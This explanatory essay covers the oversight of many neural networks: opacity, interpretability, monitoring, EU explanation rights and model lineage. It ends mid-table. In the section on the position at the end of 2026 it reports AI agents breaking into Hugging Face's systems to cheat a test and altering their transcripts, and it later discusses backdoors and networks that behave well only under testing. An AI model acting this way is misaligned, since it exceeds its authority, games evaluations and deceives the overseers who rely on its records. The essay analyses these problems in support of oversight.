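# Overseeing large numbers of neural networks: the limits of interpretability and the problem of opacity

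## Neural networks, opacity and the size of the task

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that people wrote. Neural networks translate text, recognise faces, screen loan applications and run chatbots and coding assistants. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people use the leading AI systems each week. The people who build a network can usually measure how well it performs, but they can explain why it gave a particular answer much less often. The difficulty is greater for anyone responsible for many networks at once, such as a regulator, a hospital group or a company that hosts other people's software.

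### A network small enough to write out

One standard teaching example has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. It comes from Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), and lecturers still use it, among them Cinar and Gaussier (2020), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, and Kang. The task is "exclusive or": the output should be 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by some numbers, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. The whole network is three lines:

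h1 = max(0, 1·x1 + 1·x2 + 0)

h2 = max(0, 1·x1 + 1·x2 − 1)

output = 1·h1 − 2·h2 + 0

The nine numbers in those lines are the network's weights, also called parameters. (Textbooks call the three added constants "biases", but nothing here turns on the difference.) The weights stay the same whatever the input. The values of h1 and h2 are activations, and they change with every input:

| Inputs x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | Output |
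|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

It is easy to explain why this network works. The first hidden unit counts how many inputs are 1, and the second, which is active only when both inputs are 1, cancels that count.

A person picked those nine numbers. Training finds such numbers by trial and correction. Suppose eight of the nine are already right, and the weight on h2 in the last line is −1 when it should be −2. The network still answers three of the four cases correctly, because h2 is zero in all three. On the input 1, 1 it outputs 2 − 1 = 1, and the right answer is 0. Take the error to be the square of the gap, so 1. The slope of the error with respect to the faulty weight is 2 × gap × h2, or 2. Training moves the weight a small step against the slope:

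new weight = old weight − step size × slope = −1 − 0.1 × 2 = −1.2

The output falls to 0.8 and the error to 0.64. Another step takes the weight to −1.36, and further steps move it towards −2. Real training starts from random values and adjusts all the weights together, a very large number of times, without anybody deciding what a hidden unit should be for.

The results look quite different from the tidy version. *Feedforward Neural Networks*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's artificial intelligence textbook, compares the two on a slightly larger task with three inputs, where the output should be y if x is 1 and z otherwise. "Squash" here stands for the sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.

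| | Weights chosen by hand | Weights found by training |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | max(0, x + y − 1) | max(0, 2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74) |
| h2 | max(0, −x + z) | max(0, 3.62x + 4.01y + 0.228z − 3.84) |
| Output | squash(−5 + 10·h1 + 10·h2) | squash(−4.42·h1 + 6.64·h2 + 4.95) |

In the hand-made network, each hidden unit stands for one way of getting a 1, either x and y both hold or x fails and z holds. The trained network is right to within 1%, but its method is less intuitive. When both hidden units are at zero, the bias of 4.95 keeps the output close to 1. The first hidden unit pushes the output down in every case except when x is 0 and z is 1. The second becomes large only when x and y are both 1, and then it outweighs the first. Working this out takes a few minutes of arithmetic for a network with eleven weights. Two training runs can also produce networks that differ in every weight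 but behave in nearly the same way. Poole and Mackworth remark that easy-to-explain weights do not arise in practice, and that realistic networks have too many parameters for anyone even to try to explain them.

The same textbook trains a network to recognise handwritten digits, with 784 inputs (one per pixel), 512 hidden units and 10 outputs. This network has 407,050 weights and still gets about 3% of new images wrong. Kimi K3, a language network whose weights anyone may download, has 2.8 trillion, according to Henry (2026) in *Unread, Not Unreadable*. A person who looked at one weight every second would need nearly 90,000 years to see them all.

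Developers train networks of that size in stages. Bengio and colleagues describe a first round of training that runs for weeks or months over billions or trillions of examples and produces a base model ("model" is the field's usual word for a trained network). Further training on a smaller collection, such as radiological images, then adapts the base model to a particular purpose, producing a fine-tuned model with its own weights. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed while the network runs.

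### Opacity, and what people do about it

A system is opaque when people cannot explain why it gives the outputs it does. Opacity differs from secrecy, which a company can end by publishing its network's weights. Anyone with the weights can then repeat every calculation and still be unable to explain the output.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, contrasts neural networks with ordinary software. If a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver, that is because somebody programmed it to. When a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another. Amodei quotes a colleague's remark that such systems "are grown more than they are built". In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg makes the same point with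 a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works.

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a network, in terms that people can understand and check. The few minutes of arithmetic on the eleven-weight network were a small example, but interpreting a large network is far more ambitious. In ABS-CBN's *Inner workings of AI an enigma*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called grasping a whole language model "somewhat analogous" to fully understanding the human brain. The interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic, claiming that people can now understand most neurons (the individual units) in networks of up to trillions of weights. Henry, who reports the claim, says it is based on preliminary audits and, at the trillion-weight scale, one hand-picked slice, which is thin support for a statement about most neurons. Even a full catalogue of what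 each neuron responds to would not show how the neurons combined to produce a given output. Opacity is a matter of degree, though, and it has decreased in places.

Monitoring means checking networks repeatedly while they are in use, rather than once before release, and it does not require an explanation of the network. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a system's "monitorability" as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and other available evidence. Many of these systems are agents, which are networks connected to tools such as a web browser or a code editor so that they can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Many also write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. In a typical monitoring setup, one AI agent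 reviews the actions and written reasoning of another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Henry objects that this amounts to reading what the system writes about itself, when one could read its activations, which are what it computes.

Ethical oversight requires more than monitoring or interpretability. It means finding out whether a system treats people acceptably, with the power to correct it and to hold someone responsible. If a lender's network turns down mortgage applicants, monitoring can count the refusals, and interpretability, where it succeeds, can show what they were based on. Amodei notes that the law requires mortgage decisions to be explainable, which keeps opaque networks out of that business. But a correct explanation doesn't help a refused applicant unless someone can change or withdraw the network and someone is held responsible for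 the refusals. Bengio and colleagues note that assigning responsibility is difficult because it is spread across the developer of the model, the builder of the application, the organisation that deploys it and the user.

Engineers often use "oversight" more narrowly. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) use the word to mean tracking what agents do while they are in use and understanding what happened after an incident. Ethical oversight requires this, but a lender could have full oversight in this sense and still treat its applicants badly.

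### Three meanings of "many networks"

People who talk of overseeing many networks may have any of three situations in mind, and each multiplies a different part of the work.

A large number of neural networks may mean many different sets of weights. A hospital group that buys forty diagnostic networks from forty suppliers has forty files to inspect, and a clean result on one doesn't prove that the next is sound. Such files multiply because making a new one takes few resources. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable networks on as few as 1,000 examples taken from a stronger one, and public repositories now list millions of networks. But the files are often related. A fault in one widely used network can spread to everything built on it, and even networks that separate developers trained may share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar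 ways. There are therefore fewer independent things to check than there are files, but nobody can estimate how many fewer without knowing which network came from which.

They may instead mean many copies of one set of weights. When millions of people use the same chatbot, the operator is running many copies of a few files. Inspecting a file once covers every copy of it, but each copy receives its own inputs and produces its own activations and outputs, so the amount of activity to oversee grows with the number of copies. The exclusive-or network with the faulty weight of −1 shows why this matters. Every copy has the fault, but it produces a wrong answer only when the input is 1, 1, so a copy that never receives that input will always answer correctly. Copies used as agents can differ even more, since each may have different instructions, tools and stored notes.

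Or they may mean networks that act on one another. For example, two copies of the correct exclusive-or network can be wired so that each one's output feeds the other's first input. If copy A's second input is fixed at 0, A repeats whatever it receives, and if copy B's is fixed at 1, B reverses it. When the two run in turn, B's output alternates between 1 and 0 without end. All eighteen weights are correct, and so is every output for its input. The oscillation comes from the wiring, so inspecting the weights alone would not reveal it. The number of interactions to follow can grow much faster than the number of networks. Ten networks make 45 possible pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. The count of pairs is an upper limit, since most networks in the world never exchange anything, but a group of agents that share a message board may come much closer to it.

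### The position at the end of 2026

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attracted wide attention in July 2026 for breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data, during a test of coding ability. They were looking for ways to cheat on the test, according to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). In written reasoning quoted by VandeHei and Allen in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), one agent acknowledged that the break-in was out of bounds, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A check on that agent with no peers present might well have missed this. Outside investigators later worked mainly from transcripts, some of which the agents had altered, and as far as the published accounts show, nobody examined the network's activations.

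Developers openly say that they do not fully understand what they make. Amodei wrote in 2025 that outsiders who are alarmed by this "are right to be concerned". He has a commercial interest in the matter, since his company hopes to sell interpretability as an advantage, but admitting ignorance of one's own product is an unusual way to promote it. In June, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Researchers warn advanced AI agents are quietly creating a knowledge gap* that Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, sees a "narrowing window to understand AI". In September, VandeHei and Allen quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests whether its models pursue the aims their developers intended. Hubinger wrote that such auditing "is starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, for example from interpretability.

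There is also some evidence that the task is becoming harder. While testing leading models before release, Taylor and colleagues at AISI tracked the properties that make monitoring possible. They reported on 2 December that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Two months earlier, AISI had judged in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices used to oversee the most advanced systems. Both assessments concern a small number of very capable models and have little bearing on the hospital's forty diagnostic networks, where the problem is more likely to be that nobody has time to inspect them.

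### A million invented networks

In an invented example, an overseer is responsible for a million networks, each with different weights. They descend from 500 base models, an average of 2,000 networks per family. One hundred of the networks have a serious fault, so the base rate, meaning the share of all the networks that have the fault, is 1 in 10,000. A real overseer would not know how many networks were faulty, but fixing the number in advance makes it possible to calculate how many of them a given method would catch and how many sound networks it would flag by mistake.

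Suppose a specialist could read one network thoroughly in a working day, which is far too generous an estimate for a large one. A million networks would then take one person more than 4,500 years, and the 500 base models a little over two. Reading only the base models would catch faults that their descendants inherited but miss every fault introduced by later training. The hundred in the example could all come from one bad ancestor or from a hundred unconnected mistakes. The example also counts only sets of weights, but any of the million might be running in one copy or in fifty thousand, and some might be passing messages to others.

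The overseer must first decide what counts as a serious fault and what evidence would establish one, because every later check depends on that choice. The next step is to list the networks and record which came from which. The overseer can then examine a few closely, probably the ancestors of large families, but can only quickly screen the weights of the rest. Since some faults show up only on particular inputs, the overseer also has to watch networks while they run and notice when their inputs no longer resemble the data used to test them. Someone must decide how suspicious a result has to be to raise an alarm. With 9,999 sound networks for every faulty one, setting that threshold even slightly too low can produce far more false alarms than real ones. People or other AI systems then have to review the alarms, and someone needs the authority to withdraw a network when an alarm turns out to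 be right.

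## Deciding what ethical oversight has to know

Anyone who sets out to oversee a lender's networks has to settle what would count as treating applicants badly, and then what would show that it had happened. Brent Mittelstadt and four co-authors drew up a list of such worries in *The Ethics of Algorithms* (2016), a review of the academic literature, and grouped them under six headings:

- Inconclusive evidence: a correlation that holds across a thousand people can be wrong about any one of them.
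- Inscrutable evidence: nobody can see how the data led to the conclusion.
- Misguided evidence: the data were poor or slanted to begin with.
- Unfair outcomes: some people fare worse than they should, even where the evidence is sound.
- Transformative effects: algorithms change how people see the world, or how much control they have over their own affairs.
- Traceability: it is hard to work out who should answer for a harm.

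Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues built on these six headings when they updated the review in 2021. Opacity is the second. An overseer may be able to address several of the others even if the network stays opaque, so when planning, it helps to sort the questions by the evidence needed to answer them.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Does anyone have to understand the network's workings? |
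|---|---|---|
| Do some groups fare worse than others? | Statistics on outputs, with each person's group known | No |
| Why did this person get this decision? | An explanation of that case | To some extent |
| Who is responsible? | Records of who built, changed, sold and approved the network | No |
| Does the network have aims that testing would not reveal? | Evidence from inside the network | Yes, for the most part |

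The table omits transformative effects because the evidence for them is outside the network. For example, researchers have to study a chatbot's users to learn whether it makes them lonelier.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Suppose a lender's network refuses 36% of applicants from one group and 30% from another. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about once in 230 times, so the overseer has good evidence of a real difference without inspecting the network's weights. With 100 applicants in each group, chance would produce it more than a third of the time. A network that makes few decisions can therefore be unfair for years before statistics on its decisions reveal it.

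The count also requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to, and data protection law restricts collecting facts such as ethnicity or religion. The European Union loosened this restriction slightly in 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), organisations that build or use any AI system may now process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The permission is optional, and it previously covered only the builders of "high-risk" systems.

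An overseer cannot work out what fairness is from statistics. If 20% of one group of loan applicants and 30% of another would default, a network that predicted every default perfectly would refuse the two groups at different rates without making any errors. It would satisfy an overseer who wants equal error rates but not one who wants equal refusal rates. Someone has to choose between these standards, and understanding the network's weights will not help them do it.

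Explaining a decision about one person requires a different sort of evidence, which the lender can often get by running the network again with altered inputs. Suppose the network rejects an applicant who earns €1,800 a month and has missed two payments. The lender raises the income step by step until the network approves the application at €2,150. The lender then restores the original income and removes the missed payments, and the network approves again. Researchers call these results counterfactual explanations. If the application form has ten items with ten possible values each, changing one item at a time takes 90 runs, changing two at a time takes another 3,645, and trying every combination would take ten billion.

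Both answers about this applicant are true, but they suggest different remedies, and the lender can choose which one to send. Neither shows why the network weighs income as it does, or whether income is a proxy for something else, such as age. The method also works badly on rich inputs, such as a 5,000-word bank statement read by a language network, because there is no short list of things to vary.

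Establishing who is responsible for a system depends mainly on records. If one company trained the base model, another fine-tuned it for lending and a bank put it to use, an investigator needs to know who changed what, who tested it, what they found and who approved it. Companies keep most of these records private. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publishing more will not solve this for the most capable systems, because many details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They want independent auditors to see the confidential material, including the networks' internals, the training process and governance records, much as financial auditors see a company's books. They set out four levels of assurance, and at the highest an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company. They say the top two levels are not yet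 feasible, so an overseer who relies on company records today still has to trust the company to some degree.

Hidden aims are the hardest case. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in training, that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger occurs in one loan application in a million, a tester who tries 10,000 ordinary applications has about a 1% chance of finding it. More testing would slowly improve those odds, but it would help much less with a network that had learned in training to behave well whenever its input looked like a test. Such a network's outputs would look good under testing, so the overseer would want evidence from its activations or weights. The training data may show where a backdoor was introduced, but training records have no entry for an aim that nobody planted.

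### Does opacity rule oversight out?

Many people think that opacity makes all of this futile. Their argument can be set out in four lines:

1. Ethical oversight means finding out whether a network treats people acceptably, correcting it if it does not, and holding someone responsible.
2. Each of these requires knowing why the network gives the outputs it does.
3. Nobody can know that about a large neural network.
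4. Therefore nobody can ethically oversee a large neural network.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The first premise only restates what ethical oversight means. Nearly all of the dispute is over the second premise, and the rest is over the third.

The best case for the second premise starts from contestation, people's ability to challenge what an institution does to them. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a basic interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. They need to know the rules beforehand so that they can plan, and afterwards how the rules led to their result so that they can spot mistakes and object. This matters most with institutions that have power over people and are hard to avoid, such as employers, courts and, for most people, banks. An applicant who is told only "the system declined you" cannot plan,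 spot mistakes or object.

Much of what Vredenburgh asks for does not require anyone to understand the network's internals. An applicant who learns that two missed payments made the difference can check whether there really were two. Planning is harder, because "Approved at €2,150" is true of one applicant on one day, and a different applicant may need €2,600. If a network follows no rule short enough to state, nobody can publish the rule in advance, and people lose a real aid to planning. Opacity therefore does harm, but it is far from making every decision impossible to contest.

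A second argument concerns consent. It seems odd to say that someone has agreed to let a network assess them if even its makers cannot explain how it does so. Alex John London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) contains the standard answer, though London's main target is the broader demand that medical AI be explainable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain. They still do not fully know why lithium steadies mood. Patients agree to such treatments on the basis of trials that measured the benefits and risks. London adds that medicine has often gone wrong by trusting a plausible account of how a treatment works over a trial. London cares more that someone has carefully checked how well a treatment or system works, and for whom.

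I find this convincing for diagnosis — 

where a biopsy can later show whether the network was right, and much less so for lending. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so nobody can run the equivalent of the trial without lending to some of them anyway. There is also a problem of numbers. Every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, whereas each round of fine-tuning produces a new set of weights, and a trial of last year's version is weak evidence about this year's. The hospital group with forty diagnostic networks would need forty trials, and more after each update.

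The third argument concerns responsibility. It may seem unfair to blame developers for an output they could not have foreseen, but the law does not usually excuse people for failing to understand something they chose to use. For example, the owner of a dog that bites a child is not excused by not knowing why it bit. People can be blamed for deploying a network without adequate tests, or for leaving it running after complaints, and records can establish both. Opacity does make it harder to divide blame precisely. When a fault might have come from the base model or from later fine-tuning, the company that built the model and the company that fine-tuned it can blame each other, and an investigator who cannot locate the fault may be unable to choose between them.

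In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and co-authors raise a different objection to the argument, which is that people are opaque too. A loan officer's stated reasons may be made up after the decision, yet we accept them without examining the officer's brain. They conclude that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people, and that the kind of reasons people give one another should be enough for machines as well. This bears on the third premise because "why" can be a question about the mechanism or about which facts about the applicant made the difference. Nobody can fully describe the mechanism of a large network, but reruns can often show which facts made the difference.

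There are still decent grounds for holding a neural network to a higher standard than a person. A court can cross-examine a loan officer, who can be fired for lying. The prejudices of a bank's 200 loan officers partly offset one another, whereas a single network applies the same mistake to every applicant. People are also used to judging the reasons of minds like their own, but that experience is a poor guide to a neural network. These differences justify more testing than anyone would ask of a new employee, though not a demand for an account of every neuron.

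Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, largely accepts that opacity is intolerable where stakes are high, and draws a practical conclusion. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) is summed up fairly well by its title. Explanations added afterwards are at best approximations, Rudin argues, since an explanation that matched the network perfectly would make the network unnecessary. And for data that come in meaningful columns, such as age or number of previous offences, simple models often do as well as complicated ones. Rudin's best-known example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest in three cases:

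- the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20;
- the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences;
- the defendant has more than three previous offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its predictions were about as accurate as those of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used and whose workings are secret.

Anyone can read those rules and object to them. The first one counts against young men for their age and sex. In a network, the same bias might go unnoticed among thousands of weights. Rudin's proposal covers only part of the field, because no short list of rules can read a chest scan or hold a conversation, and a list with a million branches would be no easier to follow than a network. But that part includes most credit scoring. At one minute each, one overseer could read a million three-line rule lists in about ten years, whereas reading a million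 networks would take 4,500 years on a generous estimate. Rudin also suggests a milder rule, and it is hard to think of a good reason to refuse it. It would require anyone who sells an opaque model to report how accurate the best interpretable alternative is.

The second premise is thus false as a general claim. Overseers can measure unequal outcomes and assign a good deal of responsibility without knowing why a network does what it does, and they can often explain a single decision well enough for someone to contest it. The premise does seem true of hidden aims, because overseers can't rely on a network's outputs to reveal them. Hidden aims are a much greater worry in an agent with access to a company's servers than in a small credit scorer, which has little room for them but could still carry a backdoor.

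### A phone contract for ten euros a month

Courts have had to decide what an explanation must contain. The leading European ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy.

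CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The company went to court, claiming a trade secret. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", but in October 2019 a federal court held that this was not enough. The company provided nothing more, yet the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the decision, declined to, saying the company had already done its duty. CK sued again.

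The next court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she scored on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. She had good reason to check, because the information she had already received showed her credit standing as very good, while the refusal was based on the opposite assessment.

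The Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet that duty, because she could not be expected to follow either. But the complexity of the calculation does not excuse a company from explaining it. The judges suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the actual assessment differed from the one it had shown her.

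It is slightly unclear how much CK is entitled to know about the use of each item of her data. Under the English text of the judgment, the explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release with no legal force, adds "and how they have been used". The duty to explain the principles applied probably requires the company to explain this too.

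Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business secret, but the Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a rule. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret, or other people's personal data, must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Secrecy can therefore still limit what CK learns, but an independent body, rather than the company, decides the limit.

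The ruling has less to do with opacity than it first appears. Nothing in it indicates that the score came from a neural network, and the expert's list of factors, values and intervals resembles an ordinary points table. Dun & Bradstreet could presumably have explained the score but preferred not to. The statement that complexity is no excuse matters more for a lender with a large network, which might be truly unable to explain its scores. That lender can probably comply by rerunning the network, but if it cannot do even that, the law does not exempt it for not knowing.

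The right also applies only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, an earlier ruling, SCHUFA, extended this to cover a score on which someone else "draws strongly" when deciding about a contract. The right may still not cover a decision by a bank clerk who treats the score as one consideration among several.

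### The AI Act's duties and their new dates

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds three duties concerning "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment, policing and credit assessment. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices, that can also make an AI system high-risk.

Article 13, as adopted, sets out what the builder of a system (the "provider") owes the organisation that uses it (the "deployer"). The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. It must come with instructions that cover its purpose, its accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it while it runs. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions,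 guard against relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it. Neither article requires anyone to explain the network's internal workings, and a provider could satisfy much of Article 13 with careful test results.

Article 86 is the only one of the three that gives a right to the person affected. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, that person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even if the decision was not solely automated, so it could help the applicant whose bank clerk had the final say. It covers only the uses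 listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. It would generally not help a patient whose scan a diagnostic network misread, because such networks normally count as high-risk through medical-device law rather than Annex III. An opinion piece for AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that the article will have limited practical effect because the GDPR right still overshadows it.

All three duties were due to start by August 2026 for Annex III uses. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The position in December 2026 is as follows.

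| Duty | Owed by and to | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, transparency | Provider to deployer | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| Article 14, human oversight | Provider, for the benefit of those who oversee the system | The same dates |
| Article 86, explanation | Deployer to the person affected | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in effect |

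The last row needs explaining. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right to explanation in Chapter IX, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* keeps the general start date of 2 August 2026 for that chapter. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. Before the amendment, a consumer manual from the Austrian social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave August 2026 as the start date. A consumer seeking an explanation today would probably have to rely on the GDPR.

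The amended Article 111 also exempts systems that were on the market before the new dates from the Act's high-risk rules, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The European Union's legislators made clear that once one unit is lawfully on the market, further units of the same type and model are exempt as long as the design stays the same. A lender could therefore keep adding copies of a 2027 network for years without having to meet the requirements of Articles 13 and 14. The amendment does not settle the important question of whether a round of fine-tuning counts as a significant design change.

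### When millions of people are owed an explanation

CK's case concerned one decision by one company. It took more than five years to get from the federal court's decision to the ruling in Luxembourg, and the judges then sent it back to Vienna to be finished. Suppose that a thousand of the million hypothetical networks assess credit, and that each makes 5,000 decisions a year. If one applicant in fifty asks for an explanation, the lenders must answer 100,000 requests a year. At half an hour each, answering them would occupy about thirty people full time.

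Software can produce explanations faster. At 90 runs per decision and a thousandth of a second per run, a single machine could rerun all five million decisions, changing one item at a time, in about five days. This makes producing explanations practical, at least for networks with short application forms. Checking that the explanations are true is harder. CK's contradictory paperwork came to light because she fought for years and a court appointed an expert, and few people will do that over ten euros a month. If lenders claimed trade secrecy in only one request in a hundred, authorities and courts would face a thousand disputes a year. They would have to weigh each one individually, because the Court of Justice has ruled out deciding them by a general rule.

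Even a complete set of truthful explanations can leave a shared fault undetected. If ten lenders use networks that each wrongly refuse one sound applicant in twenty, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten refuse the same sound applicant is about one in ten trillion. If all ten networks inherited the same mistake from one base model, the chance could be as high as one in twenty. The applicant would receive ten letters, each accurately explaining one lender's decision, but none would mention that the networks share a base model, which the lenders themselves may not know. Contesting one refusal would leave the other nine in place. Someone has to compare decisions across lenders to notice the pattern, and an individual right to explanation doesn't make anyone responsible for doing so.

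The law requires an account of the procedure actually applied, so a lender has to explain the version of the network that made the decision. A lender that retrains every month has used twelve sets of weights by the end of the year, and the thousand lending networks have used 12,000 between them. Rerunning an old application through the current version could give a clear explanation that doesn't apply to the original decision. CK was refused before October 2019, and the company still owed her an explanation in 2025. To explain a neural network's decision after that long, a lender would need to have kept the old weights, the applicant's data as they stood at the time, and a record of which version was running that day.

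## Listing the networks and tracing their origins

The ten lenders could find out that they share a base model if somebody kept a list of networks that recorded where each one came from. The closest thing to such a list is the public collection hosted by Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million models there. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) puts the total for July 2026 at 2,942,466, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* now gives over 3 million.

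Erfan and colleagues found that users created 1,145,805 of those models in 2025. That is about one every 28 seconds. If each specialist could examine one network per working day, which is optimistic, keeping up with the new models would take about 4,500 specialists.

theCUBE Research reports that 85.6% of the models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of the repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. An overseer with a million networks might therefore start with the 15,000 most downloaded. But a rarely downloaded network can still matter because of the networks derived from it, and a hospital can run a network for years without downloading it again.

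The list is also privately owned. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that the chipmaker Nvidia was acquiring Hugging Face for $13 billion. No public body maintains anything comparable, so an overseer who relies on the collection depends on its owner to keep it open.

### What the entries leave out

Each entry can include a "model card", a page on what the network is for and how well it works. Probably about a third of models have no card. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models, and Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found none for 36% of about 800,000 models. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) puts the share without a card at over 50% in one passage and over 60% in another. The higher figure may come from the 2024 analysis, which found that about 60% of models had either no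 card or an uninformative one.

There is also a field for the parent, the network this one was made from. Bin Adil and Aamir point out in *modelDNA* (2026) that the field is optional and that nobody verifies it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 29.6% of 1,922,385 models had it filled in. Some of the blanks are correct, because a base model has no parent. The same paper reports that training data was listed for 7.1% of the models. Accuracy is reported for fewer than 15% of models, according to Horwitz and colleagues (2025).

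Here is what these rates would mean for the million invented networks.

| Missing from the entry | Share | Out of a million | Out of the 100 faulty ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any description | 33% | 330,000 | 33 |
| The parent | 70% | 700,000 | 70 |
| Accuracy | at least 85% | at least 850,000 | at least 85 |

The last column assumes that faulty networks are documented about as well as the others. This may not hold for networks with backdoors, since someone who plants a backdoor might well write an excellent model card.

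For an overseer, the missing parents are the worst of these gaps. A network can be traced back three generations only if three successive entries each name a parent, which would happen about 3% of the time if the blanks fell at random. Cards often name the original base model instead, which identifies the family but leaves out the intermediate networks where a fault may have entered. Fortunately, most chains are short. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) covers 109,211 models and reports that most families stop within two generations, though the longest chain had forty. Of the 33,870 models that others named as their source, 1,612 were no longer on the site, including a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that 3,038 entries still named.

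### The model atlas

In their 2025 paper, Horwitz and colleagues propose a "model atlas" that shows how networks derive from one another. Each network is a point, and each change of weights is an arrow from the old network to the new one. The change may be fine-tuning, quantisation (storing the weights with less precision to save memory) or merging, which combines the weights of several networks and so gives the new point several incoming arrows. The atlas labels points with facts such as accuracy and licence, and arrows with facts such as the data used for training. The team has mapped about 63,000 models from the better-documented parts of Hugging Face.

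An overseer who finds a fault in a base model could trace its descendants to list every network that might have inherited the fault. If the fault turns up in a descendant, the overseer can work backwards, testing each ancestor until one is sound. The fault probably entered at the step after that ancestor. The overseer needs to know which network is the parent and which is the child for both searches, because a parent's vulnerability can spread to its child but not the reverse, as Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) note in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*.

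Families also differ greatly in size. The invented families average 2,000 members, but Hugging Face (2026) counts more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### Recovering a family tree from the weights

When nobody has recorded which network was derived from which, the weights may still contain enough evidence to work it out. Horwitz and colleagues published a method for doing this in 2024, which can be illustrated with four invented networks of six weights each.

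| Network | Weights | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
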